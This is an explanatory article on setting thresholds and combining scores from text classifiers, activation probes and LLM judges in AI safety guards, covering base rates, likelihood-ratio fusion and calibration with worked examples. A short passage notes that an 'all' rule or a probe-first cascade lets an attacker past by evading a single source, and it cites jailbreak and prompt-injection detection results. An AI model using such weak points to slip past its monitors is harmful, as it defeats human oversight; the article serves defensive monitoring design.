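# Setting decision thresholds for combined safety classifiers with few labelled examples

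## What a combined safety classifier is and what its threshold does

A combined safety classifier is an automated system that uses more than one kind of evidence to check what people ask an AI model and what the model answers. Engineers usually call it a guard. It checks a prompt, a response or a whole exchange (both together), then allows it, blocks it or escalates it to a slower, more careful check. Companies that run large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, use guards because training a model to refuse harmful requests does not work reliably enough. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason for monitoring requests at Google DeepMind. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a similar combination of refusals trained into the model, classifiers around it and detection after the event.

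A guard uses its evidence to compute a score, which is higher the more likely the exchange is to be harmful, and acts when the score reaches a threshold. The action varies. According to Anthropic's 2026 help page on Claude Opus 5, some flagged requests go to a less capable model and others are stopped.

The example throughout is an invented guard for a general-purpose chat assistant that handles one million exchanges a day. One exchange in 10,000 is harmful, or 100 a day. The developer has to set the guard's threshold using 460 labelled exchanges, 400 benign and 60 harmful.

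### The three sources

The guard in the example has a text classifier, a probe and a judge. Each produces a different kind of number.

The text classifier is a language model fine-tuned (trained further) on labelled examples. It uses only the words of the exchange and returns a probability between 0 and 1. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, computes this probability by taking the probabilities a model assigns to "Safe" and "Unsafe" as its next word and rescaling them to sum to one.

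A probe is a much smaller model. Its input is the assistant's activations, the internal numbers that the assistant already computes as it processes the text. In the simplest design, the probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. The sum is a logit, which can be any number. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−z), converts a logit z to a value between 0 and 1: a logit of 0 becomes 0.5, a logit of 2 becomes 0.88 and a logit of −4 becomes 0.02. Probes need very little computation. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a paper from Anthropic, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or piece of a word). A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion operations per token.

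The judge is a general-purpose language model with a written policy in its instructions. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents a judge of this kind, which returns a conclusion and its reasoning. The prompted Gemini models that Kramár and colleagues used as judges returned only a conclusion, but a conclusion alone gives the developer no threshold to adjust. The developer in the example therefore also asks the judge for its confidence, from 0 to 100, and converts the answer to a single score, so "harmful, 90" becomes 0.90 and "benign, 90" becomes 0.10. Stated confidences are coarse, which leaves few places to put a threshold. The preprint *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that six models used only 15 to 28 of the 101 available values in tests on knowledge and mathematics questions.

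Combining such sources can reduce cost, because a cheap probe can screen everything and leave a small remainder for a more expensive model. It can also reduce errors, because the sources fail on different exchanges. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further work missed 2.4% of prompts built with known jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's safeguards), while Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a judge, missed 8.7%. But on attacks spread over several turns of conversation, the probe missed 26% and the judge 14%.

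Cunningham and colleagues tested this more directly. On jailbreak attempts, their probe's scores agreed less with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores agreed with each other, and the probe combined with a classifier let fewer attacks through than either did alone. They tuned the combination's weights on the test data, which somewhat inflates the result, but equal weights did almost as well. In the version they tried on production traffic, a probe monitored every exchange and passed about 5.5% to a classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of traffic. Both papers are developers' reports on their own systems.

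### The threshold and its operating point

Suppose the developer has merged the three numbers into a fused score between 0 and 1 and tries a threshold of 0.70. Then 4 of the 400 benign exchanges and 54 of the 60 harmful ones score 0.70 or more.

The false-positive rate is the share of benign exchanges that the guard flags, here 4 out of 400, or 1%. Recall is the share of harmful exchanges that it flags, here 54 out of 60, or 90%. The miss rate is the remaining 10%. The false-positive rate and recall make up the threshold's operating point. If the developer raises the threshold to 0.90, neither of these two rates can rise, because every exchange that reaches 0.90 had already reached 0.70.

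The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against false-positive rate for every possible threshold. Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it, the AUROC, which equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful exchange scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. The AUROC is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a random one. Its drawback is that it averages over all false-positive rates, while a classifier on a busy service has to operate at rates of 1% or less.

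Chegini and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, a small open model, as a safety classifier that reasons before it answers. At the default threshold of 0.5, its recall averaged 76.9% across nine sets of safety tests, with a false-positive rate of 15.3%, which would mean about 153,000 false alarms a day on the example's traffic. When the researchers tightened the threshold to flag at most 1% of benign texts, recall dropped to 13.8%. The same model answering without reasoning was less accurate overall but reached 40.0% recall at the 1% limit, so choosing between the two by accuracy would have meant choosing the worse one for this job.

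Other detectors also look weaker at low false-positive rates. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), the best probe detected 43% of high-stakes conversations at a false-positive rate of 1%, and the best language-model baseline detected 55%. The paper concludes that neither probes nor most of the baselines could be used alone where false alarms directly affect users.

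Choosing a point on the curve means deciding which errors are worse. Anthropic made this decision openly for Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026, when it chose a wider safety margin because of the model's cyber capabilities and accepted that its classifiers would keep blocking some benign uses.

### What a low base rate does to precision

Precision is the share of flagged exchanges that are harmful. At a threshold of 0.70, the guard flags 58 exchanges in the labelled set and 54 of them are harmful, a precision of 93%. This figure does not predict precision on live traffic, because the base rate, the share of all exchanges that are harmful, is 13% in the labelled set and 0.01% in the traffic.

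The calculation for one day of traffic goes as follows. There are 999,900 benign exchanges, and 1% of them makes 9,999 false alarms. There are 100 harmful ones, of which the guard catches 90. So 90 of 10,089 flags are right, a precision of about 0.9%. The table sets this beside a stricter threshold, for which a false-positive rate of 0.1% and a recall of 70% are assumed. (The 400 benign exchanges could not confirm a rate that low, because a single false alarm among them already makes 0.25%.)

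| | Threshold 0.70 | Threshold 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 1% | 0.1% |
| Recall | 90% | 70% |
| False alarms per day | about 10,000 | about 1,000 |
| Harmful exchanges caught per day | 90 | 70 |
| Harmful exchanges missed per day | 10 | 30 |
| Precision | 0.9% | 6.5% |

In general form:

precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

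Because harmful exchanges are so rare, false positives far outnumber true positives at both thresholds, and even perfect recall would not make precision high. A guard that caught all 100 harmful exchanges at a false-positive rate of 1% would still have a precision of only 1%. For half its flags to be correct at 90% recall, the guard would need a false-positive rate of about 0.009%, or one in 11,000 benign exchanges.

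A base rate of one in 10,000 is plausible. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and warns in a footnote that at such rates even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. People commit the base-rate fallacy when they judge a detector by its error rates and forget how rare its target is.

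Published precision figures therefore mean little without the base rate. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a preprint on monitors that try to predict a model's unethical behaviour, reports precision at an assumed base rate of 8%, which it describes as only the closest available stand-in. At that base rate, the example's guard with its threshold at 0.70 would have a precision of 89%, with the same scores and error rates. In *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), another preprint, a defence that stops 90% of attacks and wrongly interferes with 0.1% of benign interactions has a precision of 47.4% at a base rate of 0.1%. Since developers rarely know the base rate exactly, the preprint recommends reporting precision over a plausible range of base rates.

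It also notes that tests often use benign examples chosen to be difficult, so the false-positive rate they produce can be much higher than the rate on ordinary traffic. In results from Kramár and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 0.3% of ordinary short prompts but 14% of harmless cybersecurity questions that resemble attacks. Estimating the daily number of false alarms therefore requires a false-positive rate measured on the traffic itself.

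Because so few exchanges are harmful, the share of all traffic that the guard flags (1.009% at the lower threshold) is almost the same as its false-positive rate (1%). A developer can therefore choose a threshold by aiming for a flag rate on unlabelled traffic. In several of their experiments, Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds so that a classifier flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. However, recall can't be determined from the flag rate, and measuring it requires labelled examples.

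### Two tasks called calibration

Cunningham and colleagues write that they "calibrated" their thresholds, but *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) uses the word to describe whether a guard's scores behave as probabilities. It is better to keep the two apart. Probability calibration adjusts scores so that about 80% of the exchanges scored 0.8 are harmful, while threshold setting chooses the score at which the guard acts.

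Five invented exchanges are enough to separate them.

| Exchange | True label | Score | Score to the tenth power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for a bread recipe | benign | 0.62 | 0.01 |
| Question about chemical-weapons treaties | benign | 0.81 | 0.12 |
| Student's question about a famous data breach | benign | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| Request for code to break into a company's server | harmful | 0.96 | 0.66 |
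| Request for help in spreading ransomware | harmful | 0.99 | 0.90 |

In the score column, both harmful exchanges score above all the benign ones, so a threshold of 0.93 sorts the five without error. But the scores are much too high to be read as probabilities. A bread recipe would have a 62% chance of being harmful, and the expected number of harmful exchanges would be 4.3 when there are two. The last column shows the same scores raised to the tenth power. These add up to about two, which suggests they are closer to true probabilities, though five cases are too few to prove it. Raising the scores to the tenth power doesn't change their order or the ROC curve, but the threshold has to move from 0.93 to 0.48 to sort the exchanges the same way.

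Conversely, a guard that gave every exchange a score of 0.0001 would be perfectly calibrated on the example's traffic, but no threshold could make it useful.

The outputs of real guard models resemble the score column more than the last column. The 2024 study tested nine guard models on 12 benchmarks and found that they tend to be overconfident and are markedly miscalibrated under jailbreak attacks. Miscalibration need not be a serious problem for a guard with a single score, because the effect of a threshold depends only on which exchanges score above it. But it means that 0.5 can't be read as "more likely harmful than not", and it causes problems when a developer adds up scores from several sources.

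A threshold can also fail while the ranking stays intact. In the preprint *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set a probe's threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts, then replaced the underlying language model with an updated version. In the worst of 18 cases, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, yet the AUROC moved by no more than 0.0058 in any case where the rate at least doubled or halved. This happens because, if an update raises all scores by the same amount, harmful exchanges still rank above benign ones, but many more benign ones reach the old threshold.

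*The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026), also a preprint, adds that a score can order cases almost perfectly and still take so few distinct values that no threshold selects the share of cases an operator wants.

### Why labelled exchanges are scarce

Four hundred benign exchanges are easy to collect because nearly all traffic is benign, but the 60 harmful ones are hard to find. At a base rate of one in 10,000, a developer sampling at random would have to read about 600,000 exchanges to find that many harmful ones, which would take 10,000 hours at a minute each. Reading only the exchanges the guard has flagged would be far quicker, but it would leave out the harmful ones the guard missed. The harmful labels are needed to measure recall, which depends on those misses.

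Many of these judgements also need specialists. Kramár and colleagues had cybersecurity experts collect and label both their short attack prompts and the harmless questions that resemble them. Even experts sometimes disagree. When OpenAI asked clinicians to rate model responses in mental-health conversations as desirable or undesirable, their agreement ranged from 71% to 77%. They were rating responses, not whether a user's request was harmful, but their disagreement suggests that some of the 60 labels in a set like the one in the example could be wrong.

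A new policy starts with no examples. OpenAI notes that collecting enough examples to train a traditional classifier takes time and money, and that the classifier has to be retrained when the policy changes. A judge that works from the written policy needs no training examples, which is much of its appeal for new kinds of harm, although OpenAI says classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better. Setting the judge's threshold still requires labelled examples, and with only 60 harmful exchanges, each one that crosses the threshold changes the measured recall by 1.7 percentage points.

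## Combining several scores into one

The method the developer uses to merge the three scores determines which exchanges get the highest fused scores, and so how many harmful ones the guard catches for a given number of false alarms. In 1933 the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson worked out the best possible ranking. Researchers in medical testing and biometrics (recognising people by fingerprint, face or voice) have since applied their result to combinations of tests, and much of the practical evidence comes from those two fields.

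### The likelihood ratio

Let E stand for everything the sources report about an exchange. Its likelihood ratio is

likelihood ratio = P(E | harmful) / P(E | benign)

A likelihood ratio of 70 means that the evidence is 70 times as common among harmful exchanges as among benign ones. According to the Neyman-Pearson lemma, if a guard flags the exchanges with the highest likelihood ratios until it reaches its permitted false-positive rate, no other rule using the same evidence can achieve higher recall at that rate.

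This is because the likelihood ratio of a pattern of evidence equals the recall gained by flagging every exchange with that pattern, divided by the false-positive rate added. Suppose pattern A occurs in 20% of harmful exchanges and 0.5% of benign ones (a ratio of 40), and pattern B in 30% and 1% (a ratio of 30). If the false-positive rate can be at most 1%, flagging all of B gives a recall of 30%. Flagging all of A and a random half of B gives 35% at the same false-positive rate.

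The likelihood ratio does not depend on the base rate. At any given base rate, a higher ratio means a higher probability of harm, so ranking by either gives the same order. *Combining several screening tests*, a paper on cancer screening, uses the Neyman-Pearson lemma to show that this ranking gives the highest possible ROC curve at every point. The same combined score can therefore be used at every threshold.

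Barreno, Cárdenas and Tygar, in *Optimal ROC Curve for a Combination of Classifiers*, applied the lemma to classifiers that output only yes or no. Three such classifiers can produce eight patterns of outputs, and there are 256 ways to choose which patterns to flag. The best curve needs only nine of these, found by sorting the patterns by likelihood ratio and moving the cut-off down the list. They estimated the ratios by counting how often each pattern occurred in a training set, but some patterns are likely to be rare or missing there. Continuous scores can form far more than eight patterns, too many for 60 harmful examples to cover. The practical rules below all approximate the likelihood ratio in ways that require estimating fewer quantities.

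### Adding evidence, and counting it twice

The usual shortcut is to assume that the sources are independent given the label. Among harmful exchanges, knowing that the classifier fired then tells the developer nothing about whether the probe fired, and the same holds among benign ones. Under this assumption the probabilities multiply, so the likelihood ratios multiply and their logarithms add up:

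log odds of harm = log(base rate / (1 − base rate)) + the sources' log likelihood ratios

Suppose each source fires on 70% of harmful exchanges and 1% of benign ones. The sum starts at −9.21, the natural log odds for the example's base rate of one in 10,000. Each source that fires adds 4.25, the natural logarithm of 70%/1%. Each source that doesn't fire adds −1.19, the natural logarithm of 30%/99%.

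| Sources that fire | Sum of log likelihood ratios | Likelihood ratio | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −3.58 | 0.03 | 0.0003% |
| One | 1.86 | 6.4 | 0.06% |
| Two | 7.30 | 1,485 | 13% |
| Three | 12.75 | 343,000 | 97% |

These figures are reliable only if the sources are independent. Suppose we use just the classifier and the probe, and the probe is an exact copy of the classifier. When both fire, the evidence is worth a ratio of 70, the same as when one fires, but the formula counts it twice and gives 70 × 70 = 4,900. This puts the probability of harm at 33% when it is actually 0.7%.

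Real sources fall somewhere between identical and independent. If the two sources' flags have a correlation of 0.3 among both harmful and benign exchanges, both fire on 55.3% of harmful exchanges and 0.307% of benign ones. The true likelihood ratio is then 180, and the probability of harm is 1.8%. The ratio is lower than it would be under independence almost entirely because both sources fire on 31 times as many benign exchanges. Such overlap is likely in a guard, because a harmless question about malware can resemble an attack closely enough to trigger every source.

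The 400 benign labelled exchanges are too few to measure how often both sources trigger on the same benign exchange. About one would trigger both if the sources had a correlation of 0.3, and probably none would if they were independent. The developer can instead measure this overlap by running both sources on unlabelled live traffic, because almost all of it is benign. In a day's million exchanges, about 150 would trigger both sources if they were independent, and about 3,100 would at a correlation of 0.3.

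Counting the same evidence twice harms the probabilities more than the ranking. Ulery, Fellner and colleagues (2006), in *Evaluation of Selected Biometric Fusion Techniques*, compared eight ways of combining fingerprint and face scores, at a threshold that would let one impostor in 10,000 pass (equivalent to a guard flagging one benign exchange in 10,000). Multiplying likelihood ratios was the most accurate method, although it assumes the scores are independent. Combining scores helped even when they were highly dependent because two programs had analysed the same fingerprint images. If all the sources overlap to a similar degree, adding their evidence exaggerates the fused score but doesn't change the order of the exchanges much. Uneven overlap harms the ranking more, because two near-identical sources can outweigh a third that has separate information.

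Dependence can also reverse what a source's alarm indicates. In a constructed example from Barreno and colleagues, source 1 fires on 70% of positive cases and 20% of negative ones, and source 2 fires on 42.5% and 40%, so source 2 is slightly informative by itself. Flagging a case when both fire gives a recall of 32.5% at a false-positive rate of 10%, but flagging it when only source 1 fires gives a recall of 37.5% at the same false-positive rate. The best rule treats source 2's alarm as evidence against harm, so no sum with positive weights can reproduce it.

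Adding log likelihood ratios also requires every source to test the same two hypotheses. *Revisiting and Improving Scoring Fusion for Spoofing-aware Speaker Verification* (2024) covers systems that should accept only a genuine recording of the right person. One score measures whether the voice matches and another whether the recording is genuine. Together they involve four hypotheses instead of two, so the simple sum no longer follows from Bayes' rule. A guard has a similar problem if one source detects dangerous content and another detects jailbreak wording.

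### Any, all and two out of three

The simplest rules use only whether each source fires. If three independent sources each have a false-positive rate of 1% and a recall of 70%, the chance that at least one fires is 1 − 0.99³ for a benign exchange and 1 − 0.3³ for a harmful one. The chance that all three fire is 0.01³ for a benign exchange and 0.7³ for a harmful one. The table applies these rates to the example's daily traffic.

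| The guard flags when | False-positive rate | Recall | False alarms per day | Harmful caught per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any source fires | 2.97% | 97.3% | about 29,700 | 97 |
| At least two fire | 0.03% | 78.4% | about 300 | 78 |
| All three fire | 0.0001% | 34.3% | about 1 | 34 |
| (One source alone) | 1% | 70% | about 10,000 | 70 |

If the sources are independent and equally strong, the likelihood ratio depends only on how many fire, so the first three rows are points on the best possible curve. The two-out-of-three rule does better than a single source on both measures, with one-thirtieth as many false alarms.

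Correlation changes some of these figures much more than others. *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* gives limits for two medical tests that hold however the tests are related. The false-positive rate of "any" is at most the sum of the two separate rates, and the recall of "all" is at least the sum of the two recalls minus one. The same reasoning for three sources puts the false-positive rate of "any" between 1% and 3%, so the calculated 2.97% is too low by at most 0.03 percentage points. The false-positive rate of "all" can be anywhere from zero to 1%, and it reaches 1% if the same benign exchanges set off every source. The developer who expected one false alarm a day would then get 10,000.

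Positive dependence also lowers the recall of "any". *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains that when two tests are positively dependent, the second is less sensitive among the people the first one missed. In *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for a disease in sheep, the chance that both tests detect a case is the product of their recalls plus a covariance. With two sources at 70% recall and a correlation of 0.3, the covariance is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.063. The recall of "any" is then 84.7%, compared with 91% under independence, and the recall of "all" rises from 49% to 55.3%.

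Medical researchers often assume that tests are independent. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* gives two reasons: the assumption simplifies the mathematics, and manufacturers typically don't report how their tests depend on one another.

Applying a threshold to the maximum score is the same as using the "any" rule with that threshold for every source, and applying it to the minimum is the same as using the "all" rule. Both methods ignore how far the other sources agree. With a threshold of 0.70 on the maximum, the guard flags an exchange with scores of 0.71, 0.05 and 0.05 but allows one with three scores of 0.69.

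In the comparison by Ulery and colleagues, the equivalent of "any" was consistently poor, and the equivalent of "all" was usually near the top. When they combined a face score with a fingerprint score, "any" did no better than the face score alone. A strict limit on false positives probably explains part of this. If three sources share a false-positive rate of 1%, each gets about a third of a percentage point, and the share given to a weak source adds few correct detections. *Hybrid Fusion for Biometrics Combining Score level and Decision level Fusion* warns that both rules can make performance worse when the sources differ a lot in strength.

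Under "all", an attacker who learns to evade one source gets past the whole guard, while under "any" they have to evade every source. A cascade that runs its judge only after the probe fires has the same weakness as "all", because evading the probe is enough.

### Putting scores on a common scale

Rules that add scores can use more information than rules that count alarms, but the scores need a common scale first. The probe in the example produces logits that might run from −12 to 6, and the judge's confidence runs from 0 to 100. If the developer added these to the classifier's probability, the sum would depend almost entirely on the judge's score.

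Even when every score has been rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, a ranking by their sum still depends on how each source's scores are spread over that range. Suppose one exchange gets 0.90 from the classifier and 0.50 from the probe, and another gets 0.80 and 0.65. The second has the higher sum, 1.45 against 1.40. Raising the classifier's scores to the tenth power leaves the classifier's own ranking unchanged, but the sums become 0.85 for the first exchange and 0.76 for the second, which reverses their order. *Neyman-Pearson biometric score fusion as an extension of the sum rule* (2007) treats this as the essential difference between summing scores and ranking by likelihood ratio, because stretching a source's scale does not affect the likelihood-ratio ranking.

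Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *STARS*, a preprint, used quantile normalisation. Their system estimates how dangerous it would be for an AI agent to use a particular tool. It combines a static score, based on what the tool is able to do, with a trigger score, based on the user's request and what has happened so far. Each score is converted by the formula

normalised score = (score − low quantile) / (high quantile − low quantile)

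and any result below 0 becomes 0, and any above 1 becomes 1. In the default configuration the quantiles are the 5th and 95th percentiles of the validation data, which are 0.1019 and 0.4019 for the static score and 0 and 0.3202 for the trigger score. A raw value of 0.25 therefore becomes 0.49 on the static scale and 0.78 on the trigger scale. With the default weights of 0.55 and 0.45, the fused score is 0.62.

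Zhang and colleagues tested the fused score on 450 tool uses involving indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. The area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall, was 0.439 for the fused score and 0.405 for the trigger score alone. A score with no information would get 0.364. A reviewer who checked the top-scoring 10% of cases would find 15% of the high-risk ones, compared with 10% by picking at random. On familiar kinds of attack, the gain from fusion was smaller, from 0.195 to 0.204, and the fused score was less well calibrated. The tests compare the fused score only with single scores, so they don't show how much the normalisation contributed.

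A guard would also need different percentiles. Capping each score at the 95th percentile gives the top 5% of exchanges the same value, but a guard that may flag only 1% of benign traffic has to distinguish between them.

Another conversion that Ulery and colleagues tested suits a guard with few harmful examples. It replaces each score with the share of impostors who score at least as high, then multiplies the shares. For a guard, a probe score that one in 500 ordinary exchanges reaches would become 0.002, and a classifier score that one in 20 reaches would become 0.05. Their product is 0.0001, and a smaller product means a more suspicious exchange. In the biometric tests, this method consistently ranked near the top, and it needs no examples of the class the system is looking for. The developer could estimate the shares from unlabelled traffic, although the few harmful exchanges in it would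 start to distort the shares for the very highest scores. The method measures only how unusual a score is, so a source whose high scores are rare but meaningless gets as much influence as a good one.

### Averaging logits

Logits are natural to add because they are log odds. If a source's probabilities are well calibrated, its logit equals the log odds of the base rate plus the source's log likelihood ratio. Adding three logits therefore gives the sum of the log likelihood ratios plus a constant. Neither the constant nor dividing by three to get the average affects the ranking.

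Summing and averaging logits give different probabilities. If three sources each give an exchange 0.90, the average logit converts back to 0.90, while the sum converts to 0.999. The average suits sources that largely repeat one another, while the sum gives more weight to separate evidence but pushes fused scores towards 0 or 1.

Averaging logits can rank exchanges differently from averaging probabilities. Suppose the classifier and the probe give one exchange 0.9999 and 0.20, and another 0.95 and 0.95. Averaging probabilities gives 0.60 and 0.95, so the second exchange ranks higher. Averaging logits and converting back gives 0.98 and 0.95, so the first ranks higher. With logits, one very confident source can outweigh a less confident one, which is right only if its confidence is justified, and guard models tend to be overconfident. When the judge answers "harmful, 100", the score is 1 and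 the logit is infinite, so the developer has to cap the judge's scores, perhaps at 0.99.

The ensemble experiment by Cunningham and colleagues used this rule. They had a probe on Claude Sonnet 4, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 and another classifier about a third of that size. The test data were about 7,000 exchanges in which people hired to attack the system tried to obtain information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each pair of sources they computed

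fused logit = α × first logit + (1 − α) × second logit

and set the threshold to flag 0.1% of WildChat conversations, so that the combinations could be compared by the share of attacks that got through. The probe with the Haiku classifier let the fewest through. Pairing the two text classifiers brought only a modest gain.

The researchers attribute the difference to the probe's weaker agreement with the Haiku classifier, measured by Spearman correlation, which compares how two scores rank the same items. The probe learned from the same kind of data as the classifiers, with labels from another classifier, so shared training does not seem to be enough to make sources redundant. The activations presumably contain information that the text classifiers miss.

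They measured this correlation only on jailbreak attempts, where it affects recall. False alarms may overlap to a different degree. Setting every threshold on WildChat accounts for that overlap in ordinary conversation, but may not for the specialised questions that scientists ask. The researchers found that the probe flagged more benign scientific requests.

Tuning α on the test set probably exaggerated the result only slightly, because it involved choosing a single weight using 7,000 exchanges. Equal weights, which need no tuning, performed nearly as well as the best weights when the probe was combined with either classifier. The company later tried a version on production traffic with weights of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier.

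### Equal or fitted weights

The standard way to fit weights is logistic regression on the scores:

log odds of harm = b₀ + b₁ × classifier + b₂ × probe + b₃ × judge

Fitting finds the four numbers that make the observed labels most probable. It automatically puts the scores on a common scale, because a source with large numbers gets a small weight. It also accounts for overlap, since two identical sources would share the weight that one alone would receive. According to *Cross-Sensor Periocular Biometrics in a Global Pandemic* (2019), which combines programs that recognise people by the area around the eye, a weighted sum fitted this way is a well-calibrated log likelihood ratio. Ulery and colleagues rated logistic regression consistently near the top.

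With 60 harmful examples, the fitted weights depend heavily on which 60 the developer found. If some weighted sum separates all the harmful examples from all the benign ones, larger weights always fit the labels better, so the fitting procedure increases them without limit. A penalty on large weights prevents this.

The case for not fitting weights at all comes from psychology. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Dawes looked at predictions such as students' later grades. He called a formula "proper" if its weights came from an optimal fit to data and "improper" otherwise. Proper formulas had already outperformed expert judgement, and Dawes presented evidence that improper ones did too, with equal weights proving "quite robust". The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, quoted in Cook's *Robustness of equal weights* (2013), writes that equal weights on comparable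 scales are likely to predict new cases as accurately as the regression that was optimal in the original sample.

In *Model complexity*, Collins attributes much of this to the trade-off between bias and variance. Equal weights are biased because the sources are never exactly equally good, but these weights don't change from one sample to the next. Fitted weights have less bias and more variance, and with few examples the extra variance can add more error than the lower bias removes.

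A calculation shows when each approach gives higher recall. Suppose two sources give independent, normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1, and harmful exchanges average 2 higher than benign ones on source 1. The table gives recall at a 1% false-positive rate when the difference on source 2 is also 2, and when it is only 0.5.

| Weight on source 1 | Recall if source 2 is equally good | Recall if source 2 is much weaker |
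|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69% | 29% |
| 0.6 | 67% | 35% |
| 0.7 | 62% | 39% |
| 0.8 | 54% | 40% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 37% |

When the sources are equally good, equal weights are best, and a fit that wrongly arrives at a weight of 0.7 loses seven percentage points. Under these assumptions, equal weights do worse than source 1 alone when source 2 separates the two groups less than 41% as much as source 1 does. If the scores have a correlation of 0.5, this limit rises to 73%, because source 2 then adds less new information.

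The biometric results fit this pattern. When Ulery and colleagues put scores on a common scale and added them with equal weights, accuracy was inconsistent, and a weak input could lower it. A weighted sum fitted to the data was consistently among the most accurate methods. Dawes's conclusion therefore applies to a guard only if its sources are of similar strength. He also measured success by how well a numerical outcome was predicted, not by recall at a very low false-positive rate.

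For the guard in the example, equal weights on capped logits are a reasonable starting point. The developer should first check each source separately, and drop or down-weight any that is far weaker than the rest. Logistic regression is worth using when the sources clearly differ in strength or two of them nearly duplicate each other, and it also beats equal weights on held-out labelled exchanges. A compromise is to fit the regression with a penalty for moving the weights away from equal, so that a few unusual examples can't change them much.

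## Turning scores into probabilities

Probability calibration uses a guard's scores on labelled examples to fit a calibration map, a function that converts any later score into a probability. It does not change the sources or their weights.

The developer needs real probabilities to tell a human reviewer how likely a flag is to be right, or to calculate a threshold from how bad false positives and false negatives are.

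### Measuring the error

Suppose the text classifier's scores on the 460 labelled exchanges fall into four bins.

| Score | Exchanges | Mean score | Harmful | Share harmful | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 300 | 0.05 | 6 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 0.25 to 0.50 | 60 | 0.40 | 6 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 0.50 to 0.75 | 40 | 0.65 | 6 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 60 | 0.95 | 42 | 0.70 | 0.25 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, with each bin weighted by its number of exchanges:

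ECE = (300 × 0.03 + 60 × 0.30 + 40 × 0.50 + 60 × 0.25) / 460 = 0.135, or 13.5%

Many papers bin examples by the guard's confidence in its verdict, then compare that confidence with the guard's accuracy in each bin. A score of 0.10 then counts as 90% confidence in "safe".

Small bins inflate the ECE. If ten exchanges each have a 50% chance of being harmful and all score 0.50, random variation alone produces an average gap of 0.12 between the score and the share that are harmful. The ECE also doesn't measure how well the scores separate harmful exchanges from harmless ones, so a constant score of 0.13, the share of the set that is harmful, would have an ECE of about zero.

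The Brier score reflects both properties. It is the mean of (p − y)², where p is the predicted probability and y is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a benign one, so lower is better. If every exchange in a bin has the bin's mean score, the classifier's Brier score is 0.105. Replacing each score with its bin's share of harmful exchanges lowers this to 0.063. The constant score of 0.13 has a Brier score of 0.113, the worst of the three, despite its near-perfect ECE.

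A third measure, the negative log-likelihood, averages −ln(probability given to the true label). It penalizes extreme errors far more heavily than the Brier score does. A benign exchange scored 0.99 adds 0.98 to the Brier total and 4.6 to the negative log-likelihood total. If the score is 0.999999 instead, the Brier penalty rises only to about 1, while the negative log-likelihood penalty rises to 13.8.

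### Four calibration maps

In the table, s is the original score, z is its logit and σ is the sigmoid function.

| Map | Calibrated probability | Numbers to fit |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | σ(z / T) | 1 |
| Platt scaling | σ(a × z + b) | 2 |
| Beta calibration | σ(a × ln s − b × ln(1 − s) + c) | 3 |
| Isotonic regression | a staircase that never goes down as s rises | no fixed limit |

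For the first three, a developer normally chooses the numbers that minimise the negative log-likelihood on labelled examples.

Temperature scaling needs the fewest labels because it estimates only one number. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) described this one-number variant of Platt scaling as surprisingly effective. A temperature of 2 turns 0.99 into 0.91 and 0.90 into 0.75, which suits an overconfident classifier. But 0.50 stays at 0.50 whatever the temperature, so the method can't correct scores that are too high or too low across the whole range.

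The classifier in the example has that problem, because its mean score exceeds the share of harmful exchanges in all four bins. In a tutorial on calibration, Flach calls such a classifier overconfident for one class and underconfident for the other, and the remedy is to lower or raise all its probabilities. Platt scaling can do this through its constant b. With a = 0.8 and b = −1.5, the four mean scores become 0.02, 0.14, 0.27 and 0.70, and the ECE falls from 13.5% to 1.6%. Because a and b are only two numbers, they can still be estimated from 60 harmful examples, though not precisely.

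Beta calibration treats the two ends of the scale separately, so it can stretch scores near 1 while leaving those near 0 alone. It has three parameters, one more than a logistic curve, so it needs somewhat more data. Kull, Filho and Flach (2017), in *Beta calibration*, report that it is as easy to fit as a logistic curve and works better for AdaBoost and naive Bayes. Naive Bayes adds up evidence as though every piece were independent, and a guard does the same when it sums the log likelihood ratios of overlapping sources. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005), in *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning*, found that naive Bayes pushes probabilities towards 0 and 1, so a guard's summed score is likely to need the same correction.

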